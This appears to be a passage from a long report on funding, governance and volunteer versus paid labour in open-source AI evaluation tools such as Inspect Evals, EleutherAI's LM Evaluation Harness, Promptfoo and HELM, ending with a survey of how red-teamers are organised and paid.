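Volunteers also had to show that their version gave results within 5% of the original's. Running a whole test can be expensive, so many used a random sample, capped at $100 or 10–20% of the questions. But if a model gets half of a large test right, its score on 100 random questions will be off by more than five percentage points about a third of the time, even if the new code is perfect, and someone then has to investigate the mismatch. Abbas and colleagues found that such investigations were fairly common anyway, because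 researchers often do not publish the exact settings they used.

AISI paid for the library's development and maintenance, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) supported the coordination of the cohorts. The volunteers were unpaid. This arrangement uses money to make volunteering easier. It is less likely to cause a dispute like Debian's because the volunteers knew from the start that the manager was staff. They also got some training in return for their work.

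Staff still made most of the decisions about what to build. They scored each test for difficulty in a roadmap, gave some priority to neglected areas, and posted issues for the tests they most wanted. Volunteers could make suggestions or pick from those issues. The paper has three authors, all from Arcadia, and thanks several maintainers and managers by name and the other contributors as a group. That is normal for an account of running a project, and the code's public record still credits individual volunteers.

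### The $50,000 gap

Arcadia Impact began managing the library under contract to AISI in January 2025. By September, when it appealed for donations on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, it had delivered work worth about £110,000. The figure is approximate because the first contract also covered some related work. Arcadia had also spent its own money on extra contractors.

By comparison, Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact EA and AI Group Support in London* records a grant of £1,256,600 for an office, local effective altruism groups and AI safety community building. It does not mention the cohorts, so their cost is unclear, but Arcadia's community programmes had far more money available than its maintenance work.

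Arcadia had asked for enough money to increase its team from 1.5 full-time posts to 3.0, but got enough for 1.2. It blamed budget constraints and a new requirement to include 20% VAT in the contract's value.

Meanwhile, more people were using the library and contributing to it, so there were more changes to review. Arcadia aimed to give a first response to each pull request within three days and to follow up within 24 hours. It calculated that meeting its targets more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineering, and it expected to have fewer than 45. The appeal gives no period for these figures, but they are probably weekly, since 1.2 posts at 37.5 hours a week come to exactly 45 hours.

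An extra $50,000 would raise the budget for September to November from £53,000 to about £90,000 and pay for roughly three posts. The original £53,000 works out at about £44,000 per post for the three months, but the extra £37,000 would pay for 1.8 more posts at only about £21,000 each. Tax or management costs may explain the difference, but a donor could not have checked that from the published figures.

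Several of Manifund's regrantors, who have budgets of other donors' money to give away, covered the shortfall. Marius Hobbhahn, an evaluation researcher, contributed $10,000 and Neel Nanda the last $20,000. Both thought that a larger funder should take over. Arcadia had warned that without the money it might have to cut engineering so far that most reviews and bug fixes would stop. The maintenance of a library used by several governments' testers therefore depended on what a few individuals decided over a few weeks.

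Nanda wrote that evaluations were not his field and that the endorsements had helped to persuade him. Arcadia had asked users for these endorsements and published every one it received, but people with complaints seldom answer a request for a testimonial. One contributor wrote that reviews usually came within 24 hours, while Arcadia reported elsewhere in the appeal that users and contributors found slow responses a significant problem. Both could be true, because Arcadia set its targets after hearing those complaints. The most useful testimonial came from the contributor Anthony Duong, who reported that reviewers had looked at five of his six pull requests within three working days.

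Arcadia tried to keep spare capacity for urgent requests from "high-profile users", who sometimes needed help within about a day. This is reasonable because a government tester may have only a short time with a model before its release. But it also means that ordinary contributors are likely to wait longest when engineers are scarce.

Government users may also have had the most influence on which faults Arcadia fixed. When Arcadia asked for feedback that September, six people at AISI and two at CAISI, its American counterpart, sent detailed replies. But Arcadia had also interviewed more than a dozen researchers in June, including some at universities.

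### Moving between paid and unpaid work

Matt Fisher, a software engineer in Melbourne with 20 years' experience, started as a volunteer in July 2024. He became the project's main paid engineer in January 2025, when AISI's contract began, and by September he was working 20 to 30 hours a week. Arcadia seems to have already trusted him and hired him once it had the money, much as companies hired established Rust volunteers. The date he gained the right to merge code would show what being paid changed. If he already had that right as a volunteer, the contract mainly increased his hours.

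Duong moved in the opposite direction, from paid work to unpaid. In mid-2025, according to *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, he asked donors to replace as much as possible of an industry salary of about $15,000 a month. Hobbhahn gave him $10,000 and, after a good first month, another $10,000. When that ran out, Duong continued unpaid for five months. By the end he had 56 merged pull requests across the Inspect projects, including 28 in Inspect itself and 25 in Inspect Evals.

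Duong kept working after his grant ended, so payment had probably not crowded out his interest in the work. But he was still looking for long-term funding and had just asked for another $10,000, so he was working unpaid partly in the hope of being funded again. Not many people could afford to do that. Duong's total does not separate the paid months from the unpaid ones, so it cannot show whether reviewers treated him differently once his grant had ended.

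Meridian Labs, which makes software for Inspect, based a package called Inspect Harbor on code he had written. Inspect Evals now directs users to that package for some well-known coding tests, and UK AISI's *Evals* page lists Inspect Harbor's tests alongside those from Inspect Evals.

Most of the paid team worked part time. Arcadia listed six people who would work a combined 109 to 133 hours a week, and only Jay Bailey, the new technical lead, was due to work full time. One of the others was a senior engineer at an Australian bank and another was finishing a degree. They had contracts, but their working weeks were probably much like a keen volunteer's.

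Another of the six, Alexander Putilin, was working on the library for four to eight hours a week while also contracting for Anthropic, whose models the library's users test. Arcadia disclosed this in the appeal. The risk seems small, because he worked few hours and the code is public, so anyone could spot a change that favoured Anthropic's models. That safeguard depends on people checking the code, however, and Arcadia's users had reported tests that failed without any visible error.

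Bailey had spent about a year and a half as a research engineer at AISI, the library's main funder and one of its heaviest users. He therefore knew what government testers needed, which was useful for the job. His background also made the library's priorities more likely to match AISI's, even if no one at AISI asked for that.

### Whose tests the library accepted

Volunteers could port a test without an affiliation, but the test usually had to come from a well-known source. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* gives tests from major AI companies, credible academic groups and established safety organisations such as METR priority over those from less prominent sources. The maintainers generally turned down tests that one person had designed alone and nobody else had published or adopted, unless there was strong evidence that the tests were credible and useful.

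A volunteer who had invented a test for racial bias would therefore have needed to get it published or adopted before adding it to the library, whereas a volunteer with no more experience could have ported a test from Anthropic straight away. The rule favoured established institutions over unaffiliated people in designing tests, and so in deciding what is worth measuring.

Such a rule can save time for a team short of engineers. Judging whether a new test measures what its designer intended takes expertise, and the team can rely on the judgement of a journal or a respected laboratory instead. The guide also calls for existing results from at least one leading model, so that reviewers can compare a port with them, and few individuals' unpublished tests would come with such results.

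The drawback is that AI companies gain influence over how others test their models. For example, the catalogue includes Google DeepMind's own evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Even if these tests are excellent, the company decided which capabilities to look for, and making the tests easy to run will spread that choice. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that a central library could also lead everyone to use the same tests and miss the same things.

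The maintainers sometimes accepted work from small groups. In *Fit testing AI benchmarking*, Declan, a former iPhone software engineer, describes adding a test of moral reasoning under uncertainty to Inspect Evals in early 2026. The test came from CaML, a small group that builds benchmarks on how AI systems regard animals. Declan finished within three weeks. It is not clear whether anyone paid him.

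Bailey, who had reviewed the code, replied to Declan's post and suggested that people who publish a test should ask whether they would be happy for AI companies to train on it. They might object if the test covers advanced mathematics, since it could help make models more capable, but they might well be happy if it covers moral reasoning. This was Bailey's opinion, not a project rule, but reviewers' views on such questions could easily affect which unusual tests they consider favorably.

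Inspect Evals is government-funded, but its catalogue includes tests on Ugandan culture, Thai school exams, aviation rules and animal welfare, none of which is an obvious priority for a British security agency. It lists ten tests under cybersecurity and only two under bias, with another test of stereotypes under safeguards. AISI's interests may be part of the reason. So may the selection rules, which give priority to tasks that are still difficult for leading models and to those that require a model to act instead of answering questions. Many hacking tests meet both criteria, while most bias tests are sets of questions.

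### From code to listings

On 8 May 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Authors now keep new evaluations in their own repositories and submit them for listing in the library. The more than 120 evaluations already in the library stayed there.

*About the Register* gives two reasons for the change. All the tests shared one software package, so an update that one test needed could break another. Maintainers also found they could not check every submission thoroughly without making the process very slow. The designers of Helm, a tool for installing software on groups of servers, had a similar problem with their shared collection and also replaced it with an index of outside repositories.

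The stated reasons don't include money or AI-written code. Money was probably still a factor, because the maintainers could have kept checking submissions thoroughly if they'd had the money to pay enough engineers. More funding would not have solved the dependency problem, however.

To list a test, its author writes a short file that describes it and points to one exact version of the code. Users therefore run the version that was checked, even if the author later changes the code. Automated checks confirm that the repository is public, the version exists and the name is not already taken. For new entries and significant changes, Anthropic's model Claude also reads the code to check that the test can run, that the description matches what the code does, and that the code contains nothing dangerous, such as an attempt to steal passwords. Authors can appeal to the maintainers, who can overrule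 Claude.

None of these checks depends on who designed the test. According to Inspect Evals, the old quality guidelines are no longer mandatory for a listing, and users can decide how much they care about them. The volunteer with a home-made bias test can now get it listed without a publication or a famous employer, a barrier that had mattered a good deal to unaffiliated people.

A listing is weaker evidence of a test's quality than a place in the old library was, though, because maintainers used to run each new test from start to finish and compare its results with the original's. Claude can confirm that a bias test runs and matches its description, but a test can pass both checks without measuring bias. Users without time to investigate may go back to choosing tests from organisations they have heard of, so the preference for well-known sources could persist even without a rule.

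### AI-written code and the cost of review

Declan's port was his first project with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and he was working in a different programming language from the one he had used as an iPhone engineer. Agents like this save far more time for the person writing a port than for the person reviewing it, particularly with evaluations. A faulty evaluation can run smoothly and report the wrong score, where a faulty program would often crash, so someone has to read the transcripts to see what the model did.

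In a hypothetical example, a project receives five good pull requests a week, which take three hours each to review, and five bad ones, which take half an hour each to reject. If the number of bad ones rises tenfold, the weekly total goes from 17.5 hours to 40, and the project gets no more useful code. A team with 45 engineering hours a week would have only five left for its own repairs.

Maintainers of Ghostty, the terminal program, reported a similar increase. codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop* traces how the project tightened its rules. In August 2025, the project required contributors to disclose any use of AI. By January 2026, the number of bad pull requests had risen roughly tenfold or more, and the project banned AI-written changes that did not address an issue the maintainers had already accepted. In February, it added the requirement that someone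 vouch for each new contributor. The maintainers explained that the effort of writing code used to put off people who weren't serious, and that AI agents had removed that effort.

On 27 January 2026, OpenAI decided to accept code for Codex by invitation only. codenote's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* quotes a Codex maintainer who called outside pull requests a "bottleneck rather than a force multiplier". OpenAI also said that outsiders did not know the software's overall design or the company's near-term plans, a reason that has little to do with AI. Employees know these things because of their jobs, so a rule based on that reason will tend to exclude people who are not on the payroll, however good their code is.

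The makers of tldraw, a drawing tool, went further and automatically closed every outside pull request. Vaughan (2026), in *AI Slopageddon and the Open-Source Contribution Crisis*, considers OpenAI's position paradoxical because its own tool, Codex, helps produce the flood of submissions.

The maintainers of Inspect Evals are much more welcoming to AI. In their contribution guide, they encourage people to use coding agents, provided that a person reviews and tests the code before submitting it. Agents may open only draft pull requests. Contributors must write their own replies to human reviewers, because the maintainers do not want to talk to an AI that isn't labelled as one. The same rules appear in Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, a file of instructions for agents.

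The maintainers also use a language model for the first review of each pull request, and Bailey told Declan that he had spent most of his time that quarter on the project's agent tools. If models become reliable enough to catch evaluations that give wrong scores, review may stop being the scarce resource. Under the current guide, people still make the final checks.

### The limit on pull requests

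At some point in 2026 the maintainers went beyond the May change and limited all pull requests to contributors they had already approved. The rule was in force when they released version 0.22.0 on 25 September, and Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), from 23 November, repeats it, but neither announcement gives a starting date or a reason. The contribution guide, revised to reflect the May change, still welcomes bug fixes from anyone, so the limit probably came after that revision.

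An outsider who finds a fault can now describe it in an issue and upload the logs of a test run in which it occurred. The maintainers then judge how serious it is. This would make sense if AI has made fixes quick to write. The logs give the maintainers evidence they lack, that something went wrong in real use, and they could then write the fix themselves, perhaps with an agent, in less time than it would take to check a stranger's.

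A change of management may also have played a part. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks, now maintains the library. Bailey had mentioned a restructuring earlier in the year, so this may be much the same team under a new name. AISI still appears as the package's author. The package page does not name Generality Labs' funders, so it is hard to tell whether the library depends any less on AISI than it did in 2025.

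### What an outsider can still do

| | Before 8 May 2026 | After 8 May | By 25 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a new test | Submit the code for full review | List a repository | List a repository |
| Repair an existing test | Submit a pull request | Submit a pull request | Report the fault with logs, unless pre-approved |
| Maintain a new test | Mostly the paid maintainers | The test's author | The test's author |

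Getting a new test into the library is easier than it was. The procedure is not entirely clear, because *About the Register* directs authors to open an issue, while the more detailed user guide directs them to open a pull request. If the September rule also covers listings, strangers will have to open an issue. That would be a minor nuisance as long as the maintainers answer promptly.

The library has largely closed to people who want to improve its existing tests. These tests have had the most thorough checks, and several government institutes have used them.

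The September rule limits outsiders' influence whether or not they are paid. An engineer at a large company who is not on the approved list faces the same limits as a student, and the rule lets the maintainers approve volunteers. Duong, with 25 merged pull requests, would be an obvious candidate. If the list included new contractors but left out unpaid people with long records, that would be good evidence of a split between paid and unpaid contributors.

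Newcomers may lose more than established volunteers. Fisher became a paid engineer after six months of volunteering, and Duong wrote that reviewers' suggestions had helped him learn. Someone starting today can build a test alone, using a template from Generality Labs, but will get much less feedback from experienced engineers and have fewer ways to show those engineers their skills. The maintainers could partly make up for this by running more cohorts or publishing what approval requires.

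The May change also made authors, rather than contractors, responsible for maintaining new tests. A company or university can assign someone to repair a test when other software changes, but an unpaid author may get too busy to repair it. The listing will then keep pointing to the old version until that version no longer runs.

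## EleutherAI and other safety tools: who is paid and who decides

The UK government paid for Inspect Evals almost from the start. The LM Evaluation Harness, an older library that does a similar job, comes from EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met online and paid nobody for about two and a half years. Promptfoo, which developers use to test and attack their own AI applications, belonged to a company backed by venture capital until OpenAI bought it in 2026. Volunteers have maintained HELM, a collection of evaluations from Stanford University, since June 2026.

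| | LM Evaluation Harness | Promptfoo | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is paid | Some of EleutherAI's staff, and probably some outsiders through their employers | The company's team, now part of OpenAI | Volunteers maintain it |
| Who accepts changes | Maintainers, at least one of them on EleutherAI's staff | OpenAI's team | The volunteer maintainers |
| Who sets priorities | Staff for the core code, outsiders for many tests and connections to other software | OpenAI | The maintainers, who have ruled out new features |
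| What unpaid people do | Add tests and fix faults | Submit code and report faults | Review changes and keep the software running |

The first row is partly inference.

### From a chat server to a payroll

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat platform. They wanted to build a public equivalent of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had announced but not released. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) write in *EleutherAI* that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. The harness's repository dates from 28 August 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open-source projects.

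The volunteers could not afford the computing power to train a large model. Google lent them chips through a research programme, and in January 2021 CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, offered more. No money changed hands. In its account of that first year, EleutherAI said that in return it would thank CoreWeave publicly, try to make the finished model cheaper to run, and publish it. It had already planned to do the last two, so the gift did little to change its aims.

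Relying on donated computing power limited what EleutherAI could finish. A global chip shortage delayed its largest model. LBCI's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit* (2023) reports that the group eventually shelved its plan for a model the size of GPT-3, for technical and funding reasons.

Keeping volunteers was hard too. Phang and colleagues wrote that people who had been keen on a project would drift away, or deliver their part late or not at all. By early 2023 many core members had taken jobs elsewhere or started their own organisations. Leahy and Black had left to found Conjecture, an AI alignment company. Louis Castricato had started CarperAI, which worked on training models from human feedback, and Tanishq Abraham had started MedARC, which worked on medical AI.

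When EleutherAI announced it was becoming a nonprofit research institute, it said doing advanced research on top of a forty-hour week was "unsustainable for most contributors". Stella Biderman, who became its executive director, told TechCrunch that full-time staff could take on longer and more complicated projects than a volunteer group.

EleutherAI lost many of its most active volunteers before it hired anyone, and a lack of paid time seems to have been a large part of the reason. This is a different problem from crowding out, though hiring staff in 2023 may also have discouraged some of the remaining volunteers. Checking that would require comparing their hours before and after the hiring.

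The announcement also said that more than twenty regular contributors were now doing research full time. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* took this to mean that twenty scientists could work full time for EleutherAI, but the announcement did not say who employed them. Biderman worked at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton when she took on the role. EleutherAI could therefore have paid far fewer than twenty salaries in 2023.

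EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with "a dozen or so regular volunteers and external collaborators". The two groups are similar in size, but the staff probably work far more hours. If the staff average 30 hours a week and twelve volunteers give five hours each, the staff contribute 450 of the 510 weekly hours, or 88%.

Looser definitions give much higher volunteer counts. In 2025, the Chronicle of Philanthropy wrote of hundreds of volunteer researchers, and EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* counts more than 150 community researchers and more than 200 people active each month. Someone who answers one question on Discord may count as active, so the dozen regulars are a better guide to how much unpaid work EleutherAI can rely on.

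### Funders and a refused $100 million

EleutherAI's first backers as a nonprofit included the image-generator company Stability AI, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, the design software company Canva, the computing company Lambda, and Nat Friedman, who later paid for the FrontierMath pilot. Some of these companies release models that people test with the harness. Biderman said at the time that EleutherAI did not develop models at companies' request, and that having several sponsors made it more independent than having one. This did mean that no single company could close it by withdrawing. But several of the sponsors were AI companies, so a bad year for the industry could have led more than one to stop funding it.

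EleutherAI's mix of funders had broadened by February 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) lists Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network, a foundation set up by the founder of eBay, alongside Hugging Face and Stability AI. It puts EleutherAI's annual budget at under $3 million. A prominent venture capitalist had offered to raise $100 million if the group gave up its charitable status, but Biderman declined.

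Refusing more than thirty years' worth of income is good evidence that EleutherAI's leaders cared about controlling their own work, but it also made staff harder to keep. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired its employees away at three or four times their pay. A volunteer who becomes skilled enough for EleutherAI to hire may soon be hired by a company instead, and then the project has to find someone else who knows the code.

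EleutherAI has also moved away from building large models, towards studying how models work, how to evaluate them and how to make them safe. It had already described safety research as a primary motivation in 2021, and by 2023 other groups were releasing large models, so the change can be explained without the influence of Open Philanthropy, which funds a good deal of AI safety research. The cost of training probably did matter. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training a single model, which EleutherAI could not have afforded.

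Publicly funded computing is one way to depend less on companies. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman told a US Senate forum that EleutherAI and two partner institutes, Mila and LAION, had a grant to use the government's largest supercomputer. She asked for more such public spending, which would benefit EleutherAI but also groups that no company will lend chips to.

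The institute now also funds other groups, offering them grants and computing power. It says it has distributed more than $1 million to community projects. Its staff therefore influence what some outside researchers can work on, although the stated aim is for those groups to set their own agendas.

### Working in public

In its volunteer years, EleutherAI had no formal membership. Anyone could join its server and read every channel except a few for administration and moderation. A project began when someone had an idea and ran a first experiment, usually alone. If others were interested, that person recruited volunteers, asked for a share of the group's computing power and perhaps got a channel for the project. Nobody needed permission to start, but whoever allocated the computing power could decide how far a compute-heavy project got.

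For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects. They found that projects tend to choose their collaborators selectively in the early stages and that participation broadens after release. They name EleutherAI among the exceptions, along with BigScience, a project coordinated by Hugging Face that had more than 1,000 contributors from 66 nations. However, BigScience was organised on a chat workspace that people could join only by invitation, according to Phang and colleagues.

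EleutherAI's discussions were public and almost entirely in writing, so a volunteer in another time zone could read the whole discussion the next morning. This avoided the problem that GStreamer's volunteers had with office conversations.

Public discussion on the server also exposes unfinished ideas. Phang and colleagues worried that a company laboratory or a well-funded university group could take an idea from the server and publish it first. This would hurt volunteers most, because people who work on an idea in the evenings can easily fall behind people who work on it all day. Phang and colleagues decided the risk was worth taking. They also admitted they could not check every public conversation for information that might help someone do harm, and relied on members to be careful.

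When it became a nonprofit, EleutherAI promised not to restrict access or hide its research. It still runs mainly through its public server, where it says it does not strongly differentiate between employees, volunteers and collaborators from other institutions. Volunteers there can read and join the same discussions as staff.

In 2022, Phang and colleagues described people with little background in computer science becoming core contributors to EleutherAI, or even leading projects, within weeks. EleutherAI now asks people who are still learning about AI research to mainly observe. This request is based on experience and applies whether or not anyone pays them, but it probably still favours those who could get experience in a job or a degree.

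### Who changes the harness

The best recent record of who works on the harness is its release of 11 May 2026. *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) lists 59 merged changes from 35 accounts. Twenty-six of those accounts were first-time contributors, and they made 40 of the changes. The harness was getting most of its changes from newcomers, unlike Inspect Evals later that year.

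A newcomer using the name Chessing234 made 13 of the changes, more than anyone else. Most were small repairs, such as fixing a function that returned an arbitrary number from a set instead of the median. Baber Abbasi, an EleutherAI staff member, made 10, but they affected what everyone else could do. They included a redesign of the part of the software that loads tests, changes to the automated checks, an edit to the list of code owners and the release itself.

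The newcomer, Chessing234, quickly got credit as one of 30 authors named in the release, alongside founders and long-standing maintainers. Nothing here suggests that recognition depends on being paid.

The list doesn't show how much of the work was paid. Besides Abbasi, two contributors have usernames that include a company name, IBM or AMD, and together they made three changes. If all three people were paid for this work, the paid share was at least 13 of 59 changes, or 22%. It could be far higher, because most of the other usernames don't indicate an employer.

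Some of the additions suggest commercial interest. The release added support for Intel's Gaudi chips and two NVIDIA software packages, and the contributor with IBM in their username fixed the connection to watsonx, IBM's AI service. A company that wants customers to test models on its products has a reason to pay someone to write such code. EleutherAI gets a more useful tool without paying for the work, though its maintainers have to review the code and may have to fix it later. If the people who need a test have no employer to sponsor it, the test has to wait for a volunteer.

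Ecosyste.ms counts 872 commits by 59 people, and its score for how evenly they divided the work implies that the busiest person made 247 commits, or 28%. The count is undated and probably old, since the May 2026 release alone had 26 new contributors. Commits are also a poor measure of effort, because a commit can be anything from a corrected misspelling to a thousand replaced lines, and reviewing other people's work often leaves no commit.

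A check by the same service in August 2025 showed that 22 of 30 recent changes had an approving review. The other eight may have been maintainers' own routine edits, but anyone who can merge code without a recorded approval has an authority that ordinary contributors lack. The repository had a file naming code owners but none explaining how the project was governed, so a volunteer who wanted to become a maintainer would have had to ask how to do it or watch how others had done it.

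The repository also had a backlog of 628 open issues on 1 September 2025, a figure that on GitHub normally includes pull requests. According to EleutherAI's *Staff* page, a team of seven is responsible for evaluation software, but the team also handles datasets, training software and support for other groups.

### Small decisions that change scores

EleutherAI's maintainers try not to decide which tests matter. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the harness as software for running any test on any model, and contrasts it with libraries such as HELM that prescribe particular tests. A volunteer's test for racial bias would therefore fit better in the harness than in garak, which covers only security.

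They do give every test a default setup that they consider good practice. Users can change it, but many will not. The choice of setup can matter a great deal, as Biderman and colleagues found when they gave several models a set of school science questions in two ways. In one, the software leaves the possible answers out of the prompt and measures the probability the model assigns to each one. In the other, the prompt includes the answers, labelled with letters, and the model picks a letter.

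| Model | Answers hidden | Answers shown with letters |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |

Mistral leads Falcon by about 10 points with the first method and by more than 46 with the second. Neither method is wrong, but whoever approves the default method has some influence over how good a model looks, and a company would prefer the one its model does well with. Because the code is public, outsiders can see the default and argue for a different one, which is a safeguard as long as someone has the time to look.

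People from many institutions have helped to make such decisions. The paper has 30 authors from 20 institutions, including Amazon, Stability AI and several universities. Ten authors, including all three lead authors, list EleutherAI as an affiliation, but that does not mean EleutherAI paid them. Black is one of the ten, although he had left to run Conjecture by early 2023. Still, the credit is spread much more widely than in the paper on Inspect Evals.

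Biderman and colleagues also explain why independent testing requires more than a free tool. Some companies have never let outsiders use their best models. Others give access over the internet but withhold the probabilities that the first method above requires. Running a full set of tests this way is also expensive, which affects independent researchers most. Volunteers with equal standing in the project may therefore still be unable to test the most important models.

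### A programme for newcomers

By 2025 many people with no research experience were joining the Discord server and offering to help, and EleutherAI had no good way to use their help. It responded with the Summer of Open AI Research, which first ran that August. Researchers from EleutherAI, the AI company Cohere, the research group Apart and elsewhere proposed 12 projects. The organisers had expected about 100 applications and received more than 500.

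EleutherAI accepted 142 people into the programme, and 99 of them (70%) were still active at the end. It reported that the programme had no budget, so participants could not have been paid. That retention is impressive for unpaid beginners, given EleutherAI's earlier trouble keeping volunteers. A fixed end date and a mentor probably helped, although two of the projects stopped after the first week.

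At least four workshop papers came out of the programme, and more were under submission. The four papers have 27 authors, some of whom were probably mentors, so at most about a fifth of the participants were authors on them. Some participants said the programme had helped them get a job or a place on another fellowship. These reports come from people who finished and chose to comment, and those who dropped out may have got much less from it.

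The 2026 programme lasted five weeks. According to EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research*, one project required 6 hours a week and others required between 20 and 30. Someone with a full-time job could manage 6 hours, but 30 hours on top of a job would be harder than the evening work that EleutherAI had called unsustainable in 2023. The most demanding projects were therefore practical mainly for students and others with a free summer.

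Mentors choose the topics, and many of them work outside EleutherAI, so the institute's staff do not control the agenda alone. Participants can get credit, advice and practice with open tools. One project expected its participants to be comfortable with TransformerLens or SAELens, two libraries for studying what happens inside a language model. But most projects aim at a paper, a blog post or a new dataset, and few involve maintaining a shared tool, so the programme is more likely to lead to a first publication than to a say over the harness.

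### OpenAI buys Promptfoo

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring Promptfoo. Promptfoo's software sends prompts to an AI application, checks the answers and can try attacks, such as prompts meant to make the application leak data. Webster and D'Angelo, who founded the company in 2024, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that it had grown to 23 people and that more than 350,000 developers had used its software. Promptfoo's investors included Andreessen Horowitz, which also backed Arena.

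The sale was still subject to the usual closing conditions when the two companies announced it. By April, Promptfoo's repository described the project as part of OpenAI. It was still open source and had 8,187 commits, but that total doesn't show how many came from volunteers.

Both companies promised to keep developing the open-source version. The founders added that it would continue to support many providers' models. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI agents.

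The founders thanked unpaid code contributors in their announcement, but those contributors had no formal say in the sale, which is normal when a company owns a project. A volunteer may reasonably feel differently about fixing a tool for a start-up than about fixing it for one of the largest AI companies. Unlike many of the FrontierMath mathematicians, the Promptfoo volunteers were told publicly of OpenAI's role and can stop contributing.

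Promptfoo uses the open MIT licence, so other people could continue from the last open version if OpenAI neglected the project. But the licence does not oblige OpenAI to release its future work on the same terms, so OpenAI could put its best new tests only into Frontier. It could also use volunteers' past contributions there, because the licence lets anyone reuse them.

An independent version would also start without the 23 employees who know the software best, and would have to persuade users to switch.

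OpenAI has good reason to maintain Promptfoo, because it publishes a guide that shows users of its OpenAI Evals service how to recreate their tests there, and neglect would annoy those customers. The more serious worry is how OpenAI would set priorities. If a volunteer found an attack that works on OpenAI's models but not on its competitors', and submitted it as a new test, OpenAI's employees would decide when to add it. They might have a sound reason to delay it, such as repairing the weakness first, but outsiders could not easily tell this from a wish to avoid embarrassment.

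A researcher could use the public record to check whether ownership has affected the project. This would mean comparing approval times for tests that expose OpenAI's models with those for similar tests of other models, before and after March 2026. A new and lasting gap would suggest that ownership had an effect. The check would miss tests that volunteers decided not to submit or that employees never proposed.

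NVIDIA, whose employee leads garak, has a weaker version of this conflict because it earns most of its money from chips and has less to lose when a test makes one model look bad. Microsoft, which owns PyRIT, a comparable red-teaming tool, both builds models and sells access to other companies' models, so its interests are more mixed.

### HELM in the hands of volunteers

HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers will maintain the software as their time allows, but they will not add features to it or evaluations to the public rankings. The code will probably run for a long time, but individual tests may break when AI companies change or retire the models HELM connects to.

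Here the volunteers decide which bugs to fix and which changes to accept, as paid staff do in most of the other projects. They still welcome some contributions, including fixes for serious bugs and support for well-known models. A contributor has to open an issue and wait for a reply before sending code, and the maintainers will close any pull request without a linked issue.

HELM's maintainers also turn away home-made tests. A new test must be widely used, published in a peer-reviewed venue or of significant interest to a particular community. The paid maintainers of Inspect Evals had a very similar rule before May 2026. Since unpaid maintainers at a university project and contractors working for a government chose much the same rule, the reason is more likely a shortage of review time than the preferences of funders. HELM's rule is slightly more open to unusual tests, because a volunteer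 with a bias test could argue that a particular community needs it.

Anyone may copy HELM under its open licence, but the maintainers ask people planning to run a public copy to discuss it with them first and not to claim Stanford's endorsement. A group that took over the work would therefore have the code but not the university's name, which is part of why people trusted the rankings.

The volunteers' authority is also limited by what they can afford. They can reject a bad change for free, but adding a new entry to the rankings requires running a test on many models, and the companies behind the leading models charge for each run.

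## Red-teaming by volunteers, contractors and bounty hunters

HELM's volunteers can read all the code they maintain and tell anyone what they find. People who red-team a company's model depend much more on the company, which decides who may test an unreleased model and can ask testers to keep quiet in return for access. Their work is also less visible to others, because the company may quietly fix the best flaw they find, while a merged test shows its author's name for years.

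Zhang and colleagues sort red-teamers by payment, expertise and relationship to the organiser. Access, credit and freedom to publish tend to vary with these factors. The table gives typical terms, but individual schemes differ.

| Arrangement | Pay | Access to models | Credit | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Salary | Unreleased models, and often the people who built them | Mostly inside the company | Needs the employer's consent |
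| Outsourced contractors | By the hour or task | Whatever the task requires | Little | Little, under the contract |
| Invited experts | A fee, usage credits or useful contacts | Often early versions | Reputation from the association | Limited by a non-disclosure agreement |
| Bounty hunters | Only for a fault that qualifies | Often a special test version | May be able to say they took part | Often only with the company's consent |
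| Competition entrants | Prizes for the best results | Models the organiser has arranged | A ranking | Depends on the rules |
| Public volunteers | None | Models at an event, or public versions | Little for any one person | Usually the most |

The people with the best access to a model generally have the least freedom to publish. METR's work on OpenAI's models and on freely downloadable ones followed this pattern.

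### From hackers to hired testers

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, traces part of this work to the computer hackers of the 1980s. The report, written for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews with people who organise or take part in red-teaming, and on observation at three public events. Most of the quoted interviews date from the second half of 2023, so some company practices may have changed since.

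Governments and the press at first portrayed hackers as criminals. In the 1990s the security industry began to distinguish "white hats", who worked openly with companies, from "black hats", who kept their methods secret and distrusted corporations. By the end of the decade a third group, the "grey hats", was publishing software flaws on mailing lists such as Bugtraq to shame companies into fixing them. In 1998 the US Senate invited members of the hacker collective L0pht to testify about computer security, which did a lot to make hackers look like professionals.

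Some hackers then took security jobs, while others went freelance or started consultancies. Others turned to crime, and some held legitimate jobs while hacking illegally on the side. Bug bounties gave freelancers another source of income. By the early 2010s, companies such as Google and Facebook were paying outsiders for reports of faults. Most firms had previously been more likely to threaten hackers than to reward them. Singh and colleagues describe bounty hunting as gig work because it offers no job security.

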